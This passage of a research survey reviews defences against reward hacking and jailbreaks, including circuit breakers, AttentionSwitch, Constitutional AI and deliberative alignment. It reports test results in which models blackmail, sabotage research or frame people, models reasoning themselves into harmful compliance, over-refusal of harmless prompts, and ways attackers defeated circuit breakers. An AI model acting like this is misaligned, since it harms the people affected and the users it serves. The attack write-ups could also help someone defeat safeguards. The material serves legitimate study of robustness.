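PET prevented a collapse when no KL penalty was used. But its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the standard method's best, so on this task PET mostly replaced the KL penalty rather than improving on it. Using both was worse than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too much pessimism.

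*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training can increase reward hacking once a model starts learning online. In its account, the optimizer raises an ensemble's mean score by finding answers that only some members score too highly. This problem comes from optimizing the mean, so penalizing disagreement among members during online training might prevent it.

### Reward models trained on adversarial examples

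*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searches for exploits instead of penalizing uncertainty. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write answers that the target reward model rates highly but a second reward model rates very poorly. Human judges found that the attacker beat three leading reward models in 79% to 100% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

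The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. This alone is weak evidence, because the reward model had trained on that attack. But the researchers also ran ordinary reinforcement learning against the new reward model, which is a new attempt to exploit it. The language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model.

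The comparison included two ensembles, one that used the mean of its members' scores and one that subtracted the standard deviation from that mean. Adv-RM did as well as or better than both when a gold reward model was the judge, and its training was the most stable with real preference data. Adversarial examples beat a simple form of pessimism in this comparison, though the language model's best score improved only slightly.

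In their measurements, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a correlation of −0.70 for the attacker's answers, which helps to explain the result. An uncertainty penalty mostly adds noise until the optimizer reaches strange answers, where disagreement signals low quality. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to find those strange answers.

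Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. By the paper's figures, an ensemble of five would need only about 128 extra GPU-hours to train its four additional reward models, plus the compute to run them. Like an ensemble, Adv-RM can also miss answers that its reward models all overrate, because its attacker searches for answers on which two reward models disagree.

### Pessimism about unknown risks

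Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make a much more ambitious argument. They describe an idealized agent that probably avoids causing disasters of kinds that its designers never thought to describe:

1. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each a probability and updates these as evidence comes in.
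2. It keeps the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, which might be 95%.
3. It works out how each plan would do under the worst of these models and prefers the plan with the best worst case.
4. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. This is more likely when the mentor might do much better, and certain when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

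The safety proof concerns any event E that has never happened. Take a world-model that matches the real world exactly, except that reward drops to zero forever once E happens. The evidence can't count against this model until E happens, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

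(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true model at the start. If c is 0.01 and w is 0.1, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of 99.999%. With a β of 99%, the bound comes to 10, which guarantees nothing.

Designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it, which is what a defense against unknown attacks would need. But the assumptions are strong: the true world has to be among the agent's models, the models have to be rich enough to represent E, and the mentor must not cause the disaster. The agent would also need far too much computation to run in a complex environment.

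The proof also doesn't depend on E being bad, so an agent cautious enough to avoid unprecedented catastrophes may also avoid unprecedented cures. Everything an agent does is new in some detail, but the agent can still act if complicated world-models start with low probabilities, because c is then tiny for very specific events. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They give no limit on how long this takes, and they argue only informally that the agent would outperform people on complex tasks.

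*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to KL penalties, which usually keep a model close to an imitation of trusted behavior. An optimizer can exploit actions that the imitation has not confidently ruled out. A pessimistic imitation changes the rule to "Don't do anything I might never do", but the system must then be allowed to decline to act, and people may have to keep supervising it.

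### Would pessimism stop a jailbreak?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of pessimism against jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but leave adversarial prompts to future work.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) comes closest. Its model gave unsafe answers to 17 of 200 jailbreak prompts, compared with 86 for a model trained with an earlier method, Safe-RLHF. But the improvement came from a different harm-scoring model and a fixed penalty for harmful answers, not from a penalty for uncertainty. The test also used a static set of prompts.

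A pessimistic reward model can stop training from rewarding strange answers, but it probably offers only limited help against jailbreaks. Those arrive when the language model is in use, and by then the reward model usually isn't running. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that RLHF was never designed to make systems robust to attack.

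A developer could keep computing the pessimistic score and use it to choose between several answers to each prompt, as Yu and colleagues do. An unusual prompt might then lower the scores of all the answers, including refusals, and leave their order unchanged. A harmful answer in ordinary prose might not look unusual. The system would need a rule to refuse or ask a person whenever every score is low, much like the agent that turns to its mentor. Such a rule could catch some new jailbreaks, but it would also block unusual but harmless requests.

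## Circuit breakers and other changes to internal representations

Jailbreaks vary much more than the harmful answers they are meant to produce. Instructions for making a poison contain the same steps whether the attacker translated the request, hid it in a story or added a string of gibberish. Some developers therefore try to disrupt the activations that lead a model to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

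*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. When a model with circuit breakers starts a harmful answer, its activations change so much that it can't continue it, and the text turns into a refusal or nonsense.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons why circuit breakers should work against unseen attacks. First, developers only have to cover the kinds of output they want to prevent, which are far fewer than the prompts that might produce them. Second, a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control at every step. Ordinary refusal training leaves the harmful activations intact, so a prompt that gets past the initial refusal can still reach them.

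Both reasons hold only if the model has to use much the same activations to produce a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If an attacker can get the same text through activations that the training didn't disrupt, the circuit breaker won't stop it.

### The rerouting loss

The method compares two copies of the model. One stays as it was, and the other is in training. Both process the same text, and the loss depends on how their activations differ:

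L = c_s × ReLU(cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s))) + c_r × ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

- x_s is a harmful text from the "circuit breaker set", and x_r is an acceptable text from the "retain set".
- h stands for the activations of the original model, and h′ for those of the model in training.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
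- ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two sets of activations.
- c_s and c_r are the weights of the two terms.

The first term is the rerouting loss. Suppose the activations were two numbers, and the original model had (3, 4) on a harmful text. If training moves them to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty has hardly changed. At (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty disappears. Because of the ReLU, moving to the opposite direction, (−3, −4), doesn't lower the penalty further. This term doesn't specify what the model should write instead, which is why the output is sometimes gibberish.

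With the rerouting loss alone, training could succeed by scrambling the model's activations for all text. The retain term prevents this by penalizing any change in its activations for acceptable text. If the activations for a harmless conversation move from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the penalty is 1. This term is stricter than the rerouting loss because it penalizes changes in length as well as direction.

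At training step t of T, the rerouting term has weight c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and the retain term has weight c_r = αt/2T. For Llama 3 8B, α is 10, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 and the retain weight rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful activations at first and gradually gives more weight to preserving the others.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights. Training for 150 steps took 20 minutes on one A100 chip, compared with 128 chip-hours for R2D2. Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but unlike circuit breaking, it has to search for damaging changes at every step.

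Circuit breakers can also be trained to push harmful activations toward a random direction instead of away from the original one. On Llama 3, training with a fixed random direction failed to converge. With a new random direction at each step, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% when training pushed activations away from the original direction.

### What goes into the two training sets

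An uncensored language model wrote the examples in the circuit breaker set, which pair short harmful requests in many categories with harmful answers. The researchers removed any example whose wording closely matched a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing.

The retain set contains ordinary conversations and the over-refusal test XSTest. For Llama 3, the researchers added examples of it refusing harmful requests, because the retain term would not otherwise preserve the model's existing refusals. Leaving these examples out cut the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also made the model less useful.

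Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the activations that occur when a jailbreak works. The researchers therefore added training examples that contained the harmful answer without the request. This lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Circuit breakers still depend on which harms the training set covers. When Zou and colleagues trained separate versions on six categories of harm, each version did well on its own category. Versions trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities, worked better on other categories than those trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore need a fairly complete list of harms to train on, though they don't need a list of jailbreaks.

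### The 2024 results

The table shows the share of HarmBench requests for which each attack worked. The researchers used an AI classifier to judge the answers and checked its judgments by hand. The table includes R2D2, the model trained against GCG, for comparison.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, refusal training | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, refusal training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
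|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP, with reused prompts | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
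| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Changes to input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changes to activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

These are impressive figures for a method that never trained on a jailbreak. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against translation, but much worse against PAIR, TAP and prefilling. Some of the gap may come from differences in how R2D2 and the other Mistral models were trained before any defense was added.

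The models stayed about as useful as before. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00, while R2D2 scored 6.00.

The method also worked outside plain text. The researchers gave an image-reading model 133 harmful requests, each with a picture optimized to make the model comply. It complied with 91.0% of them before training and 14.3% afterwards. They also gave software agents 100 requests for harmful actions and required them to begin each reply by calling a tool. Compliance fell from 82% to 14% after training. For both tests, the researchers had added harmful examples of the same type to the training set.

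The activations changed as intended. When the researchers started a harmful answer on the model's behalf, the activations usually moved away from the original model's before the model wrote anything itself. With one disguised prompt, they changed only after the model had started writing. The researchers report that, under attack, the model commonly begins a harmful answer and then lapses into nonsense before revealing anything dangerous. A small classifier that was trained on the same data and only read the activations achieved fairly similar attack success rates.

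Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Every attack in the table failed completely against it except the one on input embeddings, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. A jailbreaker who posts as elder_plinius reportedly broke it within three hours.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Adding circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%, so circuit breakers appeared to cause very little over-refusal by comparison.

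*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, found a much larger increase in refusals on OR-Bench's suspicious-looking prompts, from 4% to 38.5%. In follow-up tests, several models answered 200 prompts sampled from each collection, and GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals.

| Model | Refused on WildChat | Refused on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
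| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

WildChat and OR-Bench measure different things. On WildChat, many of Claude's refusals concerned copyrighted characters, and some "refusals" were requests for clarification. Few of the prompts came near a dangerous topic, so they would barely reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests that touch on danger. Most OR-Bench prompts would reveal this. The model with circuit breakers refused to explain how to fill out a tax return accurately or how to grow a legal plant, while the original model answered both. In the sample, the original model refused no prompt that the model with circuit breakers answered.

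The result is also surprising because the retain set included XSTest, which contains the same sort of question as OR-Bench. Including a few hundred such questions evidently didn't protect the others.

Adding a phrase like "without breaking the law" to an innocent question often triggered a refusal, which suggests that the model reacts to suspicious words. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model also refused harmful requests without such words and harmful requests in French.

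Over-refusal makes the attack results harder to interpret, even if, as some readers of the post thought, refusing oddly worded prompts does little harm. Any model becomes harder to jailbreak if it refuses more requests, whatever defense it uses. Part of the improvement in the 2024 table may therefore come from a stricter threshold for refusal. Measuring how much would require comparing circuit breakers with a simpler defense tuned to refuse equally often.

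This cost isn't peculiar to circuit breakers, since Llama 3 refused about as many OR-Bench prompts after targeted latent adversarial training.

### Stronger attacks and what they prove

Several attacks in the 2024 table, including GCG, PAIR and the embedding attack, are normally optimized against the model under test. But they are general-purpose attacks, and an attacker who knows about circuit breakers can design one specifically to defeat them.

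*Breaking Circuit Breakers* describes two attacks on a model defended with circuit breakers. The optimized attacks in the original tests try to make the model begin its answer with a standard phrase of agreement. The first new attack aimed for a different opening, and the model was moderately vulnerable to it. The second was guided by the model's internal activations and broke the model easily, even when the attack prompt had to read as fluent text.

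Other researchers reran the embedding attack, which doesn't need to find actual words. The table shows how often it worked.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| With a different optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several answers per attack | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows more clearly that the original attack was a weak test, because the new version of the attack took no more compute to run and its settings had not been tuned. The third row also relaxes the standard for success by giving the attack several chances to produce a harmful answer.

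Nasr and colleagues' retest in 2025 also ended in complete failure for the defense, with a 100% attack success rate.

Zou and colleagues had already called the embedding attack's assumptions about the attacker unrealistically strong when they included it as a worst case. Chatbot users can type only words. People who can edit embeddings have the model's weights, so they could remove its safety training with a little fine-tuning and wouldn't need a jailbreak.

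This reply is a good argument for using circuit breakers to protect a model whose weights stay private. It doesn't support the paper's larger claim that circuit breaking removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. If changes to the input alone can still bring out that output, the model still has the ability, and the training has only blocked the usual ways of eliciting it. The reply also doesn't address the activation-guided attack. The attacker needs the weights to find the prompt, but the prompt is ordinary text that anyone could type.

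Another reply is that a defense should be judged by how much work it adds for attackers. One reader argued this in the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, and also objected that the test with a different opening had used a single example, with the opening chosen to suit it. The reader thought that if attackers needed four times as many runs for each success, and succeeded only inconsistently, that would be a very strong result for circuit breakers. Those behind the post answered that a single case is enough to disprove a claim about the worst case, and that the fourth opening they tried had worked.

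Both views are right in different situations. Making attackers do more work helps a great deal when a company can notice repeated attempts and suspend the account. It helps less if one attacker can do the work once and publish a prompt that others can copy. None of these tests measured attackers' effort, for instance in hours or queries per successful attack, in a way that would settle how much protection circuit breakers add.

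### Does circuit breaking train on attacks?

Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers among the defenses trained on existing attacks, while Zou and colleagues present them as an alternative to such training. The description of the training data supports Zou and colleagues. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers written by a language model, and the description doesn't mention jailbreak prompts, so the method isn't attack-trained in the usual sense of the term.

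Zou and colleagues used attacks in developing circuit breakers, though not in training the model. They chose settings such as α by checking the model against a fixed collection of attacks from HarmBench's validation set. The final tests also used HarmBench, so they probably included some of the same attack families. Those families don't count as unseen, even though the model wasn't trained on examples of them. The settings probably leaked only a little information about the attacks, because a few settings can't store much.

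The examples without a request are another borderline case. They were meant to imitate the state of a model whose refusal has already failed, which is close to what a prefilling attack produces. The excellent results against prefilling are therefore less surprising than the results against other attacks.

The collapse of circuit breakers in 2025 shows that a defense can avoid training on jailbreaks, do well against ten standard tests and still fail completely against someone who sets out to break it. Because circuit breakers hadn't learned to recognize a list of jailbreaks, their collapse wasn't just another case of an attack-trained defense meeting a new attack.

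### AttentionSwitch with and without jailbreak examples

*AttentionSwitch* provides the most direct evidence on whether jailbreak examples are worth including. Its defense leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads. These are components in each layer that draw information from other parts of the text, and each one produces a list of numbers. AttentionSwitch multiplies the whole list by a single factor:

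factor = exp(λ × tanh(q·w/√d + b))

Here q is the head's query, the numbers that determine which parts of the text it draws on, and d is the length of q. Training sets w and b and selects which 20% of the heads to adjust. With λ equal to log 5, the factor always lies between one-fifth and five, so the defense can weaken or strengthen a head's output but can't change its direction.

AttentionSwitch makes its adjustment only while the model reads the prompt, so it has to detect the danger then. Circuit breakers can still act after the model has started writing a harmful answer.

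Training took about a minute and used 30 examples, half of them harmful. In the plain version, all 15 harmful examples were plain requests. In the mixed version, five were plain requests, five were human-written jailbreaks and five were GCG attacks. The two versions rejected 96.4% and 96.6% of attacks, averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Without a defense, the models rejected about 71%.

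Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed examples rejected almost as many attacks, 96.1%, but the resulting models answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 98.5% for the plain version of AttentionSwitch.

The comparison between the two versions used 2,115 fixed prompts, 235 for each of nine types. One type was plain requests with no attack. Six others were GCG and similar methods that use gradients to optimize text, so the average mostly reflects attacks of that sort. The test included no translated requests or multi-turn conversations.

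The plain and mixed versions have nearly identical averages but differ widely on some tests. On DeepSeek 7B, the plain version rejected 93% of human-written jailbreaks and the mixed version only 73%, although the mixed version had trained on five of them. On OpenChat 7B, the figures were 85% and 74%. With so few examples, the choice of examples may matter more than whether they include jailbreaks. The mixed version improved to 99.1% with 120 examples, but there is no plain version trained on that many to compare it with.

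The plain version wasn't developed entirely without attacks, for much the same reason as circuit breakers. The researchers tuned the defense's settings on a small validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks.

GCG and PAIR also attacked the defended model directly in an adaptive test, which included only the plain version. The table shows the share of attacks this version rejected in each test.

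| Model | GCG, static | GCG, adaptive | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 92.8% | 71.5% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat 7B | 94.5% | 87.7% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.3% | 90.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 89.4% |

On average, the adaptive attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with about 5% for the static versions of the same two attacks. PAIR's success rate tripled, from about 6% to 18%. The same attacks succeeded about 41% of the time against the undefended models, so AttentionSwitch still helped, and it performed better than the two other defenses in the adaptive test.

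The experiment can't show whether jailbreak examples would have helped against an adaptive attack, because the mixed version was never tested against one. GCG and PAIR are also standard attacks applied to a new target. Circuit breakers did well against both in 2024, and the attacks that later broke them were stronger or more specialized. Nobody has yet reported such an attack on AttentionSwitch.

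## Training a model on written principles

Developers usually train a model to refuse by showing it requests together with the refusals they want. Suppose the requests for help with a burglary in that training data are all in plain English. The model could learn that helping burglars is wrong, or only that certain English words call for a refusal. The examples fit both lessons equally well, but a model that learned only the words will fail to refuse when someone asks in Zulu or in code.

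Some developers therefore write down what the model should do and why, and base its training on that text. They hope a model that understands why a request is harmful will recognize the same request in a form it has never seen.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks partly to training by example, which leaves the model to work out the rules for itself, and partly to models having to answer without time to think about difficult cases. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) also starts from the failure of refusal training against new jailbreaks. Its method trains models to reason about each request using a set of guidelines, and it reports significantly better resistance to unseen attacks.

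A written policy can still fail in several ways. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, list four things a model needs if a policy is to protect it:

- It has to tell its instructions apart from other text, such as a web page it is reading.
- The policy has to cover the case.
- The model has to know the policy.
- The model has to apply the policy correctly to inputs unlike those in its training.

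They compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. Better reasoning can make the model better at applying the policy, but it doesn't close loopholes in the policy itself.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the first well-known method of this kind. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless.

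1. The helpful model answers a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticize its answer by that standard, then to rewrite it. They do this four times per prompt.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another AI model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle.
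5. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness. Its scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The written principles replaced human labels of which answers were harmful or harmless, but the developers still needed a very large collection of attacks. The prompts in the first step came from red teaming. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them while trying to bait a model into harmful behavior, and a language model generated another 140,335. The reinforcement learning stage added 491,142 more, for a total of about 674,000.

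Crowdworkers who talked with the resulting models found them less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and the models almost never gave evasive answers. These conversations resembled the ones in the training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about unseen attacks. Bai and colleagues list robustness to red teaming as a remaining problem.

Two smaller experiments raise doubts about how much the principles and the criticism contributed. Using more principles didn't make the rewritten answers noticeably less harmful. Large models also did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. The model may have learned to recognize harmful content in its earlier training and needed only a prompt to apply what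 it had learned.

The model is also trained only on prompts with rewritten answers, and later with a score. Its training data doesn't include the principles or the criticisms, so it still has to infer the rules from examples. Anthropic has since used a constitution to train separate filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the policy itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

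1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it prompts along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and it writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor results.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it.
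4. In reinforcement learning, the judge model rewards answers that follow the policy.

In OpenAI's main example, a user encoded a request for help with hiding from the police. The model, o1, decoded the request in its reasoning, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, checked the policy and refused. A model has to understand an encoded request before it can help, and once it understands the request, it can check it against the policy. This is the best reason to expect the method to work against disguises the model never saw in training. This reasoning is weaker when the request looks harmless even after decoding.

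In the December 2024 tests, o1 combined resistance to jailbreaks with low over-refusal better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The jailbreak score was demanding because it averaged only the worst 10% of the answers that a collection of jailbreaks produced for each harmful request.

OpenAI also reports that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. It tested this by leaving some kinds of prompt, such as encoded or non-English ones, out of the safety training. This new-family test is fairly favorable to the method because a capable model can already read common codes and many languages, so it only has to apply a policy it knows to a request it understands. The test can't show what happens when an attacker studies how the model reasons and designs a request to get around that reasoning.

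Transfer between languages may also be incomplete. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project in which adding other languages to this sort of training helped, and translating the reasoning as well helped more. A possible explanation, which the post does not prove, is that reasoning models think in the language of the prompt, so a model that has practiced applying the policy only in English then has to apply it in another language.

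In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without deliberative alignment. He thought that reasoning would catch most of the jailbreaks he had seen in use, but expected people to develop new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

There is also evidence that the policy doesn't fully replace what a model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to their base models. Reasoning can also work against safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training on math or code, reasoning models sometimes reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. One way they did this was to assume that the user had a good purpose, without evidence and without the user claiming one.

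### Reasons compared with examples

Anthropic has compared training on reasons with training on examples more directly, though not for jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the model's own misconduct in situations where nobody was trying to extract harmful help.

They tested Claude in three fictional dilemmas where it worked as an agent and could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over the three dilemmas.

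| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

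Training on thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. To produce the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, so something else in the text must have caused the drop from 15% to 3%. The explanations are the obvious candidate, although the answers may have differed in other ways.

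To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a user's dilemma, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Giving advice about ethics was evidently not enough by itself, since without the rewrite the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The researchers also ran separate automated audits for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misconduct in the test but did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehavior in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on dilemmas like those in the test, because doing so makes the test less useful for detecting a problem that remains.

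Something similar happened with Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on the dilemmas.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

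These results make it more plausible that a model could learn a principle and apply it in new situations. They don't show that the model would withstand an attacker, because nobody rewrote the dilemmas after seeing how it responded. Kutasov and colleagues say that training directly on the problem is sensible for something as narrow as a specific jailbreak.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result, also about misconduct. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

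The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good behavior and the one trained on documents about bad behavior did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. On one test, the copy trained on bad behavior did better than the one trained on good behavior. When the models worked as agents, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

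The documents explained why the AI made its choice, so including reasons doesn't guarantee that the training will generalize. But the two companies' experiments differed. Anthropic used documents about a detailed constitution and stories about a character's inner life, and its later reinforcement learning included training against harm. OpenAI used one existing collection of scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. Either difference, or the choice of model, could explain the results.

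Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out that Claude would still do something harmful on its own in situations that their tests miss. They also don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than the same information presented as conversations, which makes it hard to predict how the training will work in new settings.

### Does more reasoning stop more attacks?

If a model can reason about a policy, giving it more time to think might make it harder to fool. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025, without training the models on the attacks.

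Longer reasoning made the models much better at resisting attacks when the rule was unambiguous. In one test, the models had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker could write anything. In another, they had to answer a question using a website that contained planted instructions. In many of these tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer, including for some attacks that an AI attacker adapted to the model's answers.

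The results were different for requests for dangerous help, where an AI attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request and learned from its failures. It regularly succeeded within a few attempts, and there was little sign that longer reasoning helped.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for general information on the topic. The answer might then break no policy, but the grader still compared it with the original request and counted the attack as a success. They compare this to a judge ruling correctly under a law that has a gap.

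That explanation is reasonable, but it only partly vindicates the defense. The success rate was overstated if the information was harmless, but if the information was useful for causing harm, the attacker got what they wanted whether or not the model followed its policy. Only checking how much the answers actually helped can distinguish the two cases.

Forty human red teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 reused attacks per level.

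| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Reused attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Red teamers had to do roughly twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they still found all 20 attacks at the highest level. Beyond level 3, more reasoning hardly reduced the success of reused attacks.

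Attackers can also try to make a model cut its reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a "Think Less" attack, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning, but most of the other attacks in the study didn't noticeably shorten it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models. They controlled how long the models reasoned by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or making the model continue. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The share of attempts in which it kept a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But another model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.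 These were static tests, and they show the same split between clear rules and harmful requests.

Longer reasoning can make a model less safe if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token of reasoning has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it shouldn't. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for forbidden content instead of the answer, longer reasoning consistently made the models do worse. One model's score for resisting planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

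How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction that the model repeats in its reasoning does no harm unless the model acts on it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but some models can use tools while they reason, so they could act on a planted instruction before they write an answer.

Reasoning also can't help much if the attack stops the model from understanding its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied this with altered images in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. On one set of these images, a version of o1 that reads pictures gave wrong answers 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

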